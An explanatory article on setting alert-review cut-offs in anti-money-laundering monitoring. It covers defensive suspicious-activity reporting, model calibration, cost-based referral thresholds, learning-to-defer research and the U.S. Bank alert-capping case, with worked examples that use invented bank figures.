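The government receives more of the true cases in the second row than in the first (315 instead of 280), but it prosecutes fewer because each report justifies less effort. This row goes slightly beyond Takáts's basic model, in which the bank has only one signal to act on. The last two rows match because a bank that reports everything singles out nobody, so the government investigates as if it had received no reports.

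The reporting rule also gives a range of workable fines. Suppose a report costs $200 and monitoring costs $20 per alert. The bank would rather risk a fine below about $19,000 than monitor, and it reports every alert if the fine is above about $273,000. Takáts concluded that the fine should be lower when laundering does more harm. The government then investigates harder, which makes a fine for not reporting more likely, so a smaller fine is enough to make the bank report every alert. He suggested lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

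Takáts's evidence was suggestive at best. US fines and SAR filings rose steeply in the years up to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. But many other things changed in those years, including investigators' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. A later Italian study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), offers stronger evidence of cause because it compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, as Takáts would expect, but the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure from a regulator can evidently make a bank look more carefully for suspicious transactions as well as report more defensively.

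### Reports as a searchable record

The dilution in Takáts's model depends on the assumption that the government sees only that a report exists. A real SAR contains names, accounts, amounts and a written explanation, and an investigator who already has a suspect can search for it years later. Defenders of broad reporting therefore argue that a SAR can be useful even if it never starts a case.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than 63.9 million searches of its data that year, most of them by federal agencies with the data built into their own systems. Only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division began with a report from a bank or other filer, but 88.6% had at least one such report about the main subject. In a survey for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by Congress's audit office, GAO, more than 72% of staff at six federal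 agencies said they had used these reports in investigations. These users most often said the reports helped them identify new subjects.

The 88.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a report about a suspect may be on file without having helped anyone, and it may not be a SAR. In 66.8% of the cases opened, the main subject had a routine cash transaction report. FinCEN's own user survey, in which 91% called the data valuable, comes with a warning about low response rates.

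Anthony argues from the same figures that the system fails, because 28.7 million reports led to only about 275 investigations. The 275 figure is an estimate for one agency, based on its average caseload in earlier years, and appears to count only cases that began with a SAR. The same method gives about 308 if cash reports and other filings are included. His stronger argument is that if reports help mostly after the police have a suspect, the police could get the records from the bank with a warrant, and innocent customers would not have to be in the database.

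A searchable record gives banks a reason to report true cases that look minor, but it is a much weaker justification for the 398 extra false escalations in the invented month. If the bank reported those customers too, it would mostly be adding innocent people to future search results. The harm depends on how well investigators can sort what they find, and Takáts's dilution matters less when the SARs contain more useful detail.

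### From alert to report to police use

Official statistics generally count reports but not the alerts behind them, so the 2018 survey is still useful, though its data are from 2017. The 19 banks filed over 640,000 SARs from about 16 million alerts, or 4% of alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that median held for all 19 banks, there would have been about 25,600 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts. This understates how much law enforcement uses SARs, since an investigator who finds one in the database may never contact the bank. A survey by the consultancy EY (2018) found that the share of alerts that became reports at banks in Europe and neighboring regions had not risen since 2014.

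Newer official figures cover only the later steps.

| | Reports filed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal year 2025 | 4.8 million SARs | 11.7% of new tax-authority criminal cases began with a SAR or another required report |
| UK, April 2024 to March 2025 | 866,616 | 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints |
| Germany, 2025 | 374,693 | 67,024 analysis reports sent to other authorities |

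Banks filed about 85% of the UK reports, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. Dividing one column by the other would be misleading because the two can count different things. In Germany, for example, a filing and an analysis report are different units, and the 374,693 filings covered 3.2 million transactions.

Filings in Germany rose by 41% in a year (Boffa, 2026, *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*), while the number of analysis reports fell by about 24%. Too many false alarms could have overloaded Germany's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the agency that receives the filings. But the FIU says it chose to concentrate on riskier and more complex cases, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. Without knowing what police did with the reports in each year, it is hard to tell whether the agency was overloaded or had become more selective.

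The same gap exists in the United States. GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use these reports, so FinCEN cannot give banks full feedback, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Agencies opened about 5.4% of cash transaction reports in FinCEN's search portal over the ten years from 2014, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Cash reports are automatic and involve no suspicion, so low figures like this, which people sometimes cite against SARs, can mislead.

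### Where the "95% false" figure comes from

The common industry claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false does not seem to be supported by any single original study. In a typical example, PCBB (2018), a company that serves community banks, states in a newsletter that "research finds more than 90% are false positives" but does not name the research.

Someone could arrive at such a number from the 2018 survey. If 4% of alerts became SARs, 96% did not. But investigators often combine several alerts into one report. If each SAR drew on two alerts, 8% of alerts contributed to a report and 92% did not. The common figure is therefore plausible as the share of alerts that lead to no report, but calling all of those alerts false assumes that the reviewers who closed them were right.

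The UBS order gives reason to doubt that transactions are innocent just because a review of them led to no SARs. In late 2020 the firm's staff noticed that a coding error had kept hundreds of transactions off its alert list. UBS reviewed them and filed no SARs. FinCEN later found that the review had included a customer whose owner was under investigation for money laundering and tax evasion, and that the UBS investigator had done no meaningful analysis of the transactions in light of that news.

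A filed report does not prove guilt either. The Bank Policy Institute stresses that SARs are not a legal judgment that anyone has committed a crime. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026) explains that Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, some of them simply because they exceed a fixed amount, and that only the FIU can declare a transaction suspicious after analyzing it. It is then up to the police to investigate. Takáts cites a false report from the United States, where a bank reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

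## Setting the two cut-offs

Both cut-offs are calculated from the costs of a review, a missed case and a false escalation, and from how often reviewers err. The calculation weights those costs by the chance that a case is reportable, so it fails if the model's score is a poor estimate of that chance.

### Calibration

In the invented month, 5 of every 100 cases scored 0.05 are reportable. Many real scores only rank cases. A case that such a model scores 0.05 is riskier than one it scores 0.04, but the true chance that it is reportable could be 0.3% or 30%, so a cost calculation cannot be based on the score.

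When a model's scores overstate the probability that a case is reportable, the training data is often the cause. Reportable cases are so rare that developers may train a model on all of them but on only a sample of the innocent ones, say 1 in 20. The odds that a training case is reportable are then 20 times too high, and the model's scores reflect those inflated odds. A score of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, corresponds to true odds of 1 to 380, a probability of about 0.26%. The inflated scores still rank cases in the same order, so a test of the model's ranking will not reveal the error.

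Some developers deliberately change the proportion of innocent cases in the training data so that the model's decisions reflect the costs of its errors. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how large that change should be. According to *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021), a well-calibrated model with an adjusted cut-off generally gives the same outcome. Adjusting the cut-off suits a bank better, because when a cost changes the bank can recalculate the cut-off without retraining and revalidating the model.

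To check calibration, a bank groups past cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that turned out to be reportable. The invented review band holds 2,500 cases with an average score of 7%, so about 175 should be reportable. Chance alone could easily move the count by 25 either way. A count of 160 would be no cause for concern, but 75 would mean that the scores overstate the risk more than twofold. Groups near a cut-off should be narrow, so each has fewer cases and provides less evidence. Among 400 cases scored close to 0.05, the expected number is 20, and anything from 11 to 29 is compatible with good calibration.

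The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, can hide a serious fault because it averages the gaps across all groups, weighting each group by its size. The invented review band holds 2.5% of the cases, so if only 2% of the band were reportable instead of 7%, it would add just 0.125 percentage points to the average. A bank should therefore check the groups around its cut-offs one by one.

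The check must also use the right outcome. Suppose first reviewers catch 80% of reportable cases and wrongly escalate 5% of innocent ones. They would then escalate 5.75% of cases that have a true 1% chance of being reportable. A bank that calibrated its model to those escalations would score these cases above its 5% cut-off. The investigators' final decisions are a better outcome to use, although they leave out the reportable cases that first reviewers closed. The bank has no decisions on cases below the lower cut-off until it samples some.

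The distortion is usually simple to correct. If the developers sampled 1 innocent case in 20, dividing the odds by 20 undoes it. When the cause is unclear, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it works with few reportable cases but cannot follow an irregular pattern. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that may only go up. It can follow almost any rising pattern, but needs far more data to avoid fitting noise. With either method, the bank should use cases the model did not train on and repeat the check as customers and criminals change their habits.

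The scores have to be accurate mainly near the two cut-offs. With an upper cut-off of 0.8, for example, the decision is the same whether a case's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). An error close to a cut-off can change the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the classic referral rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

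According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. The paper describes an alternative in which the developer tries many pairs of cut-offs on labelled cases and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. Earlier research found that this method worked better than the classic rule on real data. A bank using it could skip the calibration step but would still need correct labels on both sides of each cut-off.

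### Perfect reviewers: Chow's rule and Elkan's threshold

The classic rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose every error costs the same amount and a referral costs c times that amount. For a case with probability p of being positive, the system errs with probability p if it answers "negative" and 1 − p if it answers "positive". It should refer the case when both of those probabilities exceed c. The system therefore answers "negative" when p is below c, answers "positive" when p is above 1 − c, and refers everything in between. If each error cost $400 and each review cost $50, c would be 0.125 and people would decide the cases with p between 12.5% and 87.5%. If a referral costs at least half as much as an error, the system should not refer any cases.

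Chow's two-class rule treats both errors as equally bad. Elkan dealt with unequal costs, without a referral option: choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If a missed case costs M and a false escalation costs F, leaving a case alone has an expected cost of pM, and sending it to an investigator has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The two are equal at

p = F ÷ (F + M)

With invented costs of $400 for a false alarm (F) and $5,000 for a missed case (M), the cut-off F / (F + M) is 7.4%. Software commonly defaults to 50%. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, calls that default "most likely not optimal".

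A bank needs both ideas because its costs are unequal and it has a third option, a review at cost r. We assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the case unflagged | pM |
| Give it to a perfect reviewer | r |
| Send it straight to an investigator | (1 − p)F |

Review is cheaper than leaving the case alone when p is above r ÷ M, and cheaper than going straight to an investigator when p is below 1 − r ÷ F. If a review costs $50, the lower cut-off is 1% and the upper one is 87.5%. These formulas leave out the cost of investigating a truly reportable case, because the bank pays it whichever way the case arrives. They also assume that investigators get every case right.

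The dollar figures must not count the same harm twice. Elkan warned against cost tables that make no economic sense, and a bank could easily produce one by entering a $5,000 loss for each case it misses and a $5,000 gain for each case it catches. The difference between missing and catching a case would then be $10,000 instead of $5,000, which would set the lower cut-off at half its proper value.

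M can differ between customers. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) allows the cost of an error to vary from case to case. If missing a large cross-border scheme did $50,000 of harm, perfect reviewers should see such cases with scores of 0.1% or higher. A bank can therefore set a separate lower cut-off for each broad group of customers or transactions.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

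Real reviewers close some reportable cases and escalate some innocent ones. Let Se be their sensitivity and q their false-escalation rate, which is one minus their specificity. A review then has an expected cost of

r + p(1 − Se)M + (1 − p)qF

The first term is the reviewer's time, the second is the harm from reportable cases she closes, and the third is the cost of innocent cases she escalates. Comparing this with pM gives the lower cut-off. Review pays when

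p > (r + qF) ÷ (Se·M + qF)

Comparing it with (1 − p)F gives the upper cut-off. First review stops paying when

p > ((1 − q)F − r) ÷ ((1 − Se)M + (1 − q)F)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-escalation rate of 5%, the lower cut-off is 70 ÷ 4,020, or 1.74%, and the upper one is 330 ÷ 1,380, or about 24%. The café owner's score of 0.08, or 8%, is well within this range. The expected cost is $400 if his account is left alone, $368 if it goes straight to an investigator, and about $148 if it gets a first review, including the cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

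| Reviewers (all invented) | Sensitivity | False-escalation rate | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1% | 87.5% |
| The invented bank's | 80% | 5% | 1.74% | 24% |
| Afraid of blame | 90% | 20% | 2.8% | 33% |
| Careless | 60% | 10% | 3.0% | 13% |
| Close to guessing | 30% | 20% | No band | No band |

Reviewers' mistakes narrow the band at both ends, for different reasons. At the low end, innocent cases are so numerous that even a small false-escalation rate is expensive. Take 1,000 cases that each have a 1% chance of being reportable. The bank's reviewers catch 8 of the 10 reportable ones, which avoids $40,000 of harm. But the reviews cost $50,000, and wrongly escalating about 50 innocent customers costs about $20,000 more. The net loss is about $30,000, whereas perfect reviewers would have broken even.

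When cases are likely to be reportable, the main cost of review comes from the reportable cases that reviewers wrongly close. Among 1,000 cases that each have a 50% chance of being reportable, reviewers keep 475 innocent cases from going to investigators, which saves $190,000, but they also close 100 reportable ones, which costs $500,000. The bank would do better to send all 1,000 directly to investigators. This is why the calculated upper cut-off falls from 87.5% to 24% when reviewers' sensitivity drops from 100% to 80%. The invented bank's actual upper cut-off of 20% is close to the calculated 24%.

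If reviewers are poor enough, the two cut-offs meet and the band disappears. Setting the formulas equal shows that first review is worth having only if

Se − q > r × (1 ÷ M + 1 ÷ F)

With the invented costs, the right-hand side is 0.135. The left-hand side is lower than that for reviewers who escalate 30% of reportable cases and 20% of innocent ones, so a bank with such reviewers should skip first review and send every case above Elkan's threshold of 7.4% to an investigator. A bank can't tell which row of the table applies to it unless it has measured how often its reviewers escalate each kind of case.

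The formulas also help with the 7,000 cases between 1% and 5% that the invented bank leaves unreviewed. On average 1.5% of them are reportable, which is below the calculated cut-off of 1.74%, so reviewing the whole group would cost more than it saves. But some of them score above the cut-off. If 1,500 score between 1.74% and 5%, and 39 of these are reportable, reviewing those 1,500 would catch about 31 more reportable cases and leave the bank about $52,000 a month better off, after the cost of the reviews and of 73 false escalations. Reviewing the other 5,500 would lose it about $120,000 a month.

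### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose that the bank has room for only 3,000 reviews a month, including the 500 cases that go straight to investigators. That puts the lower cut-off at 5%, whatever the cost calculation says. The bank can then run the formula backwards and ask what cost of a missed case would make 5% correct:

M = ((r + qF) ÷ p − qF) ÷ Se = (70 ÷ 0.05 − 20) ÷ 0.8 = $1,725

The bank says that a missed case costs $5,000, but its staffing makes sense only if the cost is about $1,725. Each possible cut-off similarly implies a cost for a missed case.

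| Lower cut-off | Implied cost of a missed case |
|---|---|
| 1.74% | $5,000 |
| 3% | about $2,890 |
| 5% | $1,725 |
| 10% | $850 |

The calculation is a useful test for any staffing decision. If a manager proposes to cut the team by a third, an analyst can work out where the lower cut-off would have to go and what price that implies. Whoever approves the staff cut should be willing to defend that price in writing. If they aren't, the bank has to hire, make reviews cheaper or improve its model. The inputs must be realistic for the price to be accurate. If the bank assumed that its reviewers were perfect, the same 5% cut-off would seem to imply a price of only $1,000.

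The test cannot determine the true cost of a missed case. A bank that counts only its own expected penalties might in good faith arrive at $1,725, while one that includes harm to victims could arrive at far more than $5,000. But the calculation makes the disagreement visible, so an examiner or a board member can question it.

Chow's work contains the same idea for equal error costs. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates his result that the rate at which additional referrals reduce errors equals the referral threshold. At a threshold of 0.125, the last 1,000 cases that a system refers prevent about 125 errors. Each further batch of referrals prevents fewer errors.

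Reviewing a case at 5% costs $50 and lowers the expected cost of errors by $181, so the shortage of reviewers costs the bank $131 for every such case it can't review. If the bank values each review at the $181 it could save on another case, instead of at $50, the upper cut-off falls from 24% to about 14%. Provided the investigators have time, the bank should send them the cases above 14% directly and use the freed reviews on cases just below 5%.

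### Why the band should not sit around 50%

Muric and Minton looked for the best pair of cut-offs for the same problem under a fixed budget of reviews. Their starting formula maximizes the number of true positives, whether a reviewer confirms them or the system accepts them alone, and has no penalty for false positives. Taken literally, it would make accepting every case without review the best policy. They mention other objectives in a footnote, and most of their results use F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and does penalize false positives.

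The simulations drew 10,000 scores at a time from three artificial distributions, each with a cluster of low scores and a cluster of high scores, of equal or unequal size. They tested each combination of 30 lower cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.50 and 30 upper cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.99 100 times. With equal clusters and a person reviewing up to 20% of cases, the best F1 was about 0.93. More review kept improving the results, but by less and less. Precision rose quickly with the first reviews and then levelled off, while sensitivity improved more slowly.

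They also applied the method to their own system for deciding whether two records describe the same entity. They had no correct answers for these pairs of records, so they calculated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated. This gave an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to reviewers, but it is a prediction that they did not test.

These simulations are very different from money-laundering cases. Even in the distribution with mostly low scores, about 35% of cases are positive, compared with 0.5% in the invented month. The search also covered only upper cut-offs of 50% or more, so it could not have found the invented bank's upper cut-off of 24%.

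Muric and Minton add that people should review the cases closest to 0.5 if the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible. This is sound under their assumptions. Without review, the better of the two automatic answers is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and that probability is largest at 0.5. A perfect reviewer removes all of this error, so review is most useful there. The next table gives the value of one review, before its $50 cost, as those assumptions are relaxed.

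| Score | Perfect reviewer, both errors cost $400 | Perfect reviewer, M = $5,000 and F = $400 | Invented bank's reviewer, same unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $50 | $20 |
| 7.4% | $30 | $370 | $278 |
| 20% | $80 | $320 | $104 |
| 50% | $200 | $200 | −$310 |
| 87.5% | $50 | $50 | −$828 |

Unequal error costs alone move the point where review is most valuable from 50% to 7.4%. If reviewers also make mistakes, a first review at 50% does more harm than good, because the reviewer may close a case that an investigator would have reported. A bank with a limited budget should start at about 7.4% and widen the band until its reviews run out. Optimizing for F1 also moves the band below 50%, but its position then depends on how the scores are distributed and how common positive cases are, not on what the errors cost.

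### Learning to defer

Using two fixed cut-offs treats every reviewer as having the same error rates, although one may be good at spotting shell companies and another at cash businesses. A method called learning to defer trains a model to choose who decides each case. David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed it in 2018, as Leitão and colleagues recount. They argued that a case the software is uncertain about may also confuse the reviewer, so referring cases based on the software's uncertainty alone can waste the reviewer's time. They trained two networks together, one to classify cases and one to decide whether to pass them to a person. Training penalized the system for mistakes by whichever of the two made the decision, the software or the person, and added a fixed penalty for each case passed to the person.

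Testing such systems requires thousands of decisions by identifiable reviewers, which banks do not publish. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) therefore created 50 synthetic fraud analysts in *FiFAR*. They started from a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Each analyst's chance of error depended on features of the application, and some analysts' errors depended heavily on the model's score. One group relied on few features, and another was more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. The 300 test scenarios limited how many cases each analyst could take, and some removed half the team.

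The simplest method tested was close to a two-cut-off rule. It refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until capacity ran out, and accepted the rest. Two other methods, both more elaborate, assigned cases using predictions of each analyst's errors. The measure was a weighted total of errors, with a missed fraud counting about 19 times as much as a wrongful refusal.

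When analysts from all groups were available, the simple method performed best, with a cost of 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the learned assignments and 918 for the model without people. Alves, Sampaio and their co-workers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. The better of the learned methods outperformed the simple method when the team consisted only of analysts with simple habits, such as following the model's score. It also gave slightly more equal results across age groups in most of the tests.

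A later method did better. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, introduced DeCCaF, which has three parts:

- A classifier estimates the chance of fraud.
- A second model, trained on one past analyst decision per case, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right.
- A solver assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible and nobody exceeds their workload.

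The tests of DeCCaF used the same kind of account applications, with teams of nine synthetic analysts, two alert volumes and three cost ratios, in which a missed fraud cost about 3.5, 17.5 or 88 times as much as a false alarm. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the older learning method in five of the six scenarios. In the middle-cost scenario with fewer alerts, the cost per 100 alerts was equivalent to 4.6 missed frauds when the classifier decided alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.6 with the older method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. About half of that gain came from involving people, and the rest from choosing who decided which alert.

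The sixth scenario, which combined the smaller number of alerts with the most expensive missed frauds, was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, the model of the analysts ranked their likely errors worse than chance. Money laundering could have the same problem, since missed cases are costly and confirmed ones are scarce.

Using a solver to assign alerts can also distort staff appraisals. If it gives the hardest alerts to the best analyst, her error rate rises and she looks worse than her colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. The bank can then compare its analysts fairly and retrain the system on the results.

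### Queues and deadlines

These methods divide up batches of alerts and ignore how long each alert waits. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, where waiting matters. Pix settles transfers in seconds and cannot reverse them. Software can pass a payment, hold it for review or block it. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if no analyst has reached it by then.

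Zeimarani and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which model outputs to review. The fixed rule blocked the highest scores and sent the next highest to review, while the adaptive rule raised its review cut-off as the queue grew. With six analysts, criminals kept 12% of the money they tried to take under the fixed rule, 22% under the adaptive rule and 79% without any intervention. With three analysts, they kept about 32% under either rule. At that staffing level, 77% of alerts expired before anyone looked at them under the fixed rule, compared with 12% under the adaptive rule. With four analysts, the adaptive rule at first seemed better, but ten new simulations did not confirm this.

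Shift timing mattered about as much as team size. When analysts worked evenly around the clock, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Scheduling the same number of hours for when payments arrived cut this to 2%.

The cut-offs also failed when many payments had the same score. Zeimarani and colleagues gradually added noise to the model's scores until many payments, both fraudulent and legitimate, shared the maximum value. No cut-off can separate cases with identical scores. At the worst setting, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments, and the total harm was nearly eight times the value of the money at risk, so doing nothing would have been better.

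All these figures depend on assumptions about the analysts. In the simulation, they take about six minutes per alert, stop between 50% and 85% of frauds depending on the type, and wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments, but nobody measured those rates. PixSim cites newer work on modelling analysts' fatigue or allocating limited review capacity as cases arrive. According to PixSim, that work includes neither deadlines nor irreversible payments.

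Money-laundering alerts accumulate rather than expire after half an hour, and the bank files its reports later. A bank could copy the responsive rule and raise its lower cut-off whenever the backlog grows, but US examiners' procedures advise against limiting alerts on staffing grounds alone. The bank can match reviewers' shifts to the arrival of alerts without this risk.

### Cases that no person has decided

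Leitão and colleagues raise a more basic objection to learning to defer. The original method needs a human decision on every case in the training data, but analysts see only the few cases that the software found hard. Developers can try to predict the missing decisions, but they have little reason to trust those predictions because the cases analysts saw differ systematically from the rest. The missing decisions also prevent a bank from retraining the system on data from daily use.

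Another problem with training both networks together is that the classifier learns to ignore the cases it is likely to pass on, so its score is of little help to the analyst who receives them. If no analyst is available, the software has to decide those cases without having learned to handle them.

DeCCaF avoids much of this. It trains its parts separately, needs only one decision per case, and uses only alerts that people would review anyway. Once a bank has enough confirmed outcomes, it could use DeCCaF to decide which reviewer gets which alert. The bank would still need the cost formulas for the lower cut-off, because DeCCaF learns from reviewers' decisions on past alerts, and there are no such decisions for cases that the first model never flagged.

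## Testing the cut-offs on cases nobody flagged

To find out how many reportable cases score below its lower cut-off, a bank has to review some of the cases that score there. Bankers call this below-the-line testing. Above-the-line testing examines the alerts just over the cut-off to see which reportable cases the bank would miss if it raised the cut-off.

CBUAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, recommends that institutions with large transaction volumes run both tests by raising and lowering the thresholds in a test environment and measuring the output. Institutions must also keep a record of their thresholds and the assumptions behind them. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, found that banks commonly used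 both tests but had no standard method. Banks reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also reviewed them after a surge in alerts or a new product launch.

### Running the test

A sound test for the invented bank would go like this:

1. Write down in advance which result would move the cut-off.
2. Draw random cases from every score range below 5%, including the lowest. Above the line, draw from the alerts that a higher cut-off would drop, for example those scoring 5 to 7%. Record the chance that each case had of being picked.
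3. Mix the sampled cases into the ordinary queue with the scores hidden. A reviewer who knows that the model left a case unflagged will expect it to be innocent. Unflagged cases have no alert text, so the software has to remove that text from the other files too.
4. Have a senior investigator settle every case that a reviewer escalates.
5. Estimate the number of reportable cases on each side of the line, compare it with the cost-based cut-off, decide, and keep the sample, the estimate and the reasons on file.

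The bank has to report any suspicious activity it finds in the test, just as it would after an ordinary alert.

Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* warns that the wish to limit costs can influence how analysts judge the extra cases. Each suspicious case they find is a reason to hire more analysts, so the person who controls the budget should not run the test. Deloitte also points out that when a case falls below one rule's threshold, another rule may still flag it. The bank should therefore run the whole system on past transactions and count only the cases that no rule flags.

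The same test works on alerts that software closes. One bank in the HKMA review lets a model close low-risk alerts, has people check a sample of them, and tracks the percentage wrongly closed.

### U.S. Bank: five years of tests, then none

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran below-the-line tests from at least 2007 until April 2012, when it stopped because acting on the results would have required more investigators than it had. This account comes from the *Statement of Facts* of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in 2018.

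The bank's software scored transactions every month for how unusual they were. The bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than an alert for every transaction above a chosen level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also ran 22 other rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. In June 2013 the rules for wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators looked at fewer than 100. For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators.

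Each month, U.S. Bank staff tested a small sample of items that had missed the alert threshold by less than 10%. By October 2009 they had reviewed 47 and filed SARs on 17, or 36%. The memo reporting this to the chief compliance officer gives 26%, apparently a slip. In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests reported that SAR rates over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. With the invented bank's costs, a case is worth reviewing if it has at least a 1.74% chance of being reportable, while U.S. Bank was leaving cases unopened that had perhaps a 50% chance.

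The staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to review the extra alerts. When the bank ended the tests, the reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would rise above the threshold later anyway. The employee who had come up with this argument admitted to a colleague that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The argument also didn't account for the delay in flagging those customers. The colleague left the real reason, the lack of staff, out of the minutes, partly because the OCC, the bank's regulator, could ask to see them.

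A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring tool. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with score thresholds chosen to give about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. A score cut-off can therefore still limit alerts to the number staff can review, so an examiner has to ask how the bank chose it.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that in about 2014 a consultant sampled 68 accounts that the bank's rules had picked out but that fell below the alert limits. The consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The bank then re-examined several six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports (SARs) on transactions worth about $719 million. The alert limits accounted for 1,528 of those SARs.

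That is about one SAR for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the tests. The two rates measure different things, since one SAR can cover several alerts and the re-examination included other gaps in monitoring. The tests also covered only items just under the cut-off, where reportable cases should be most common. A high rate there shows that the cut-off is too high, but applying that rate to all the unflagged cases would greatly overstate the number missed.

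The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and $75 million to the OCC, according to the prosecutors' press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but asked for only $70 million on top of that payment. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the total at $613 million, including a Federal Reserve penalty. The bank was penalized not only for capping alerts but also for failing to monitor Western Union transfers by people who were not its customers and for reporting the owner of an illegal lending business about two years late.

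In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. He had received memos warning that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin," two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and the OCC had repeatedly warned the bank. The bank had measured what it was missing, kept the caps and hidden them from its regulator, so its offense, like that of UBS, was not a misjudged cut-off.

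### How many cases to open

The invented bank leaves 97,000 cases unflagged, and 150 of them are reportable, about 1 in 650. Assume for the moment that its reviewers make no mistakes. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains no reportable case is

(1 − 150 ÷ 97,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so 63% of such tests would find nothing. That result is weak evidence that the cut-off is safe. After a clean sample of n cases, the highest rate of reportable cases that the bank cannot rule out with 95% confidence is

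1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 ÷ n. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such samples would have turned up a case. For 300 cases the limit is about 1%, which is 970 of the 97,000. With 970 missed cases, the model would be catching 350 of 1,320 reportable cases, a sensitivity of 27% instead of 70%.

The bank could sample only the 7,000 cases scoring 1 to 5%, of which 105 are reportable. A random sample of 300 would contain four or five reportable cases on average, with only a 1% chance of containing none. But it would exclude the 90,000 cases scoring under 1%, of which 45 are reportable. If the model overlooks some cases, for example because a type of laundering was missing from its training data, those cases could well score under 1%.

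A stratified sample covers both groups. The bank draws from each group separately, scales up the finds and adds the results:

missed cases ≈ 7,000 × (finds ÷ sample at 1 to 5%) + 90,000 × (finds ÷ sample under 1%)

The way the bank splits its reviews between the groups affects the precision of the estimate. If it reviews 300 cases from each and finds five missed cases in the smaller group and none in the larger, the estimate is 117 missed cases, but the larger group could still contain about 900 more. For rare outcomes, a fixed number of reviews gives the most precise estimate when it is split roughly in proportion to each group's size times the square root of its prevalence. Here that means about 30% of the reviews for the smaller group and 70% for the larger. With 3,300 reviews, a typical result would be as follows.

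| Score | Cases | Sampled | Found | Estimated missed cases | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5% | 7,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 105 | 59 to 172 |
| Under 1% | 90,000 | 2,300 | 1 | 39 | 1 to 218 |
| Both | 97,000 | 3,300 | 16 | 144 | about 85 to 335 |

The model's sensitivity is then probably between 51% and 80%, with a best estimate of 71%. A simple random sample would need about 5,900 reviews to be equally precise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the group under 1%, where one missed case found in review counts as 39 in the estimate.

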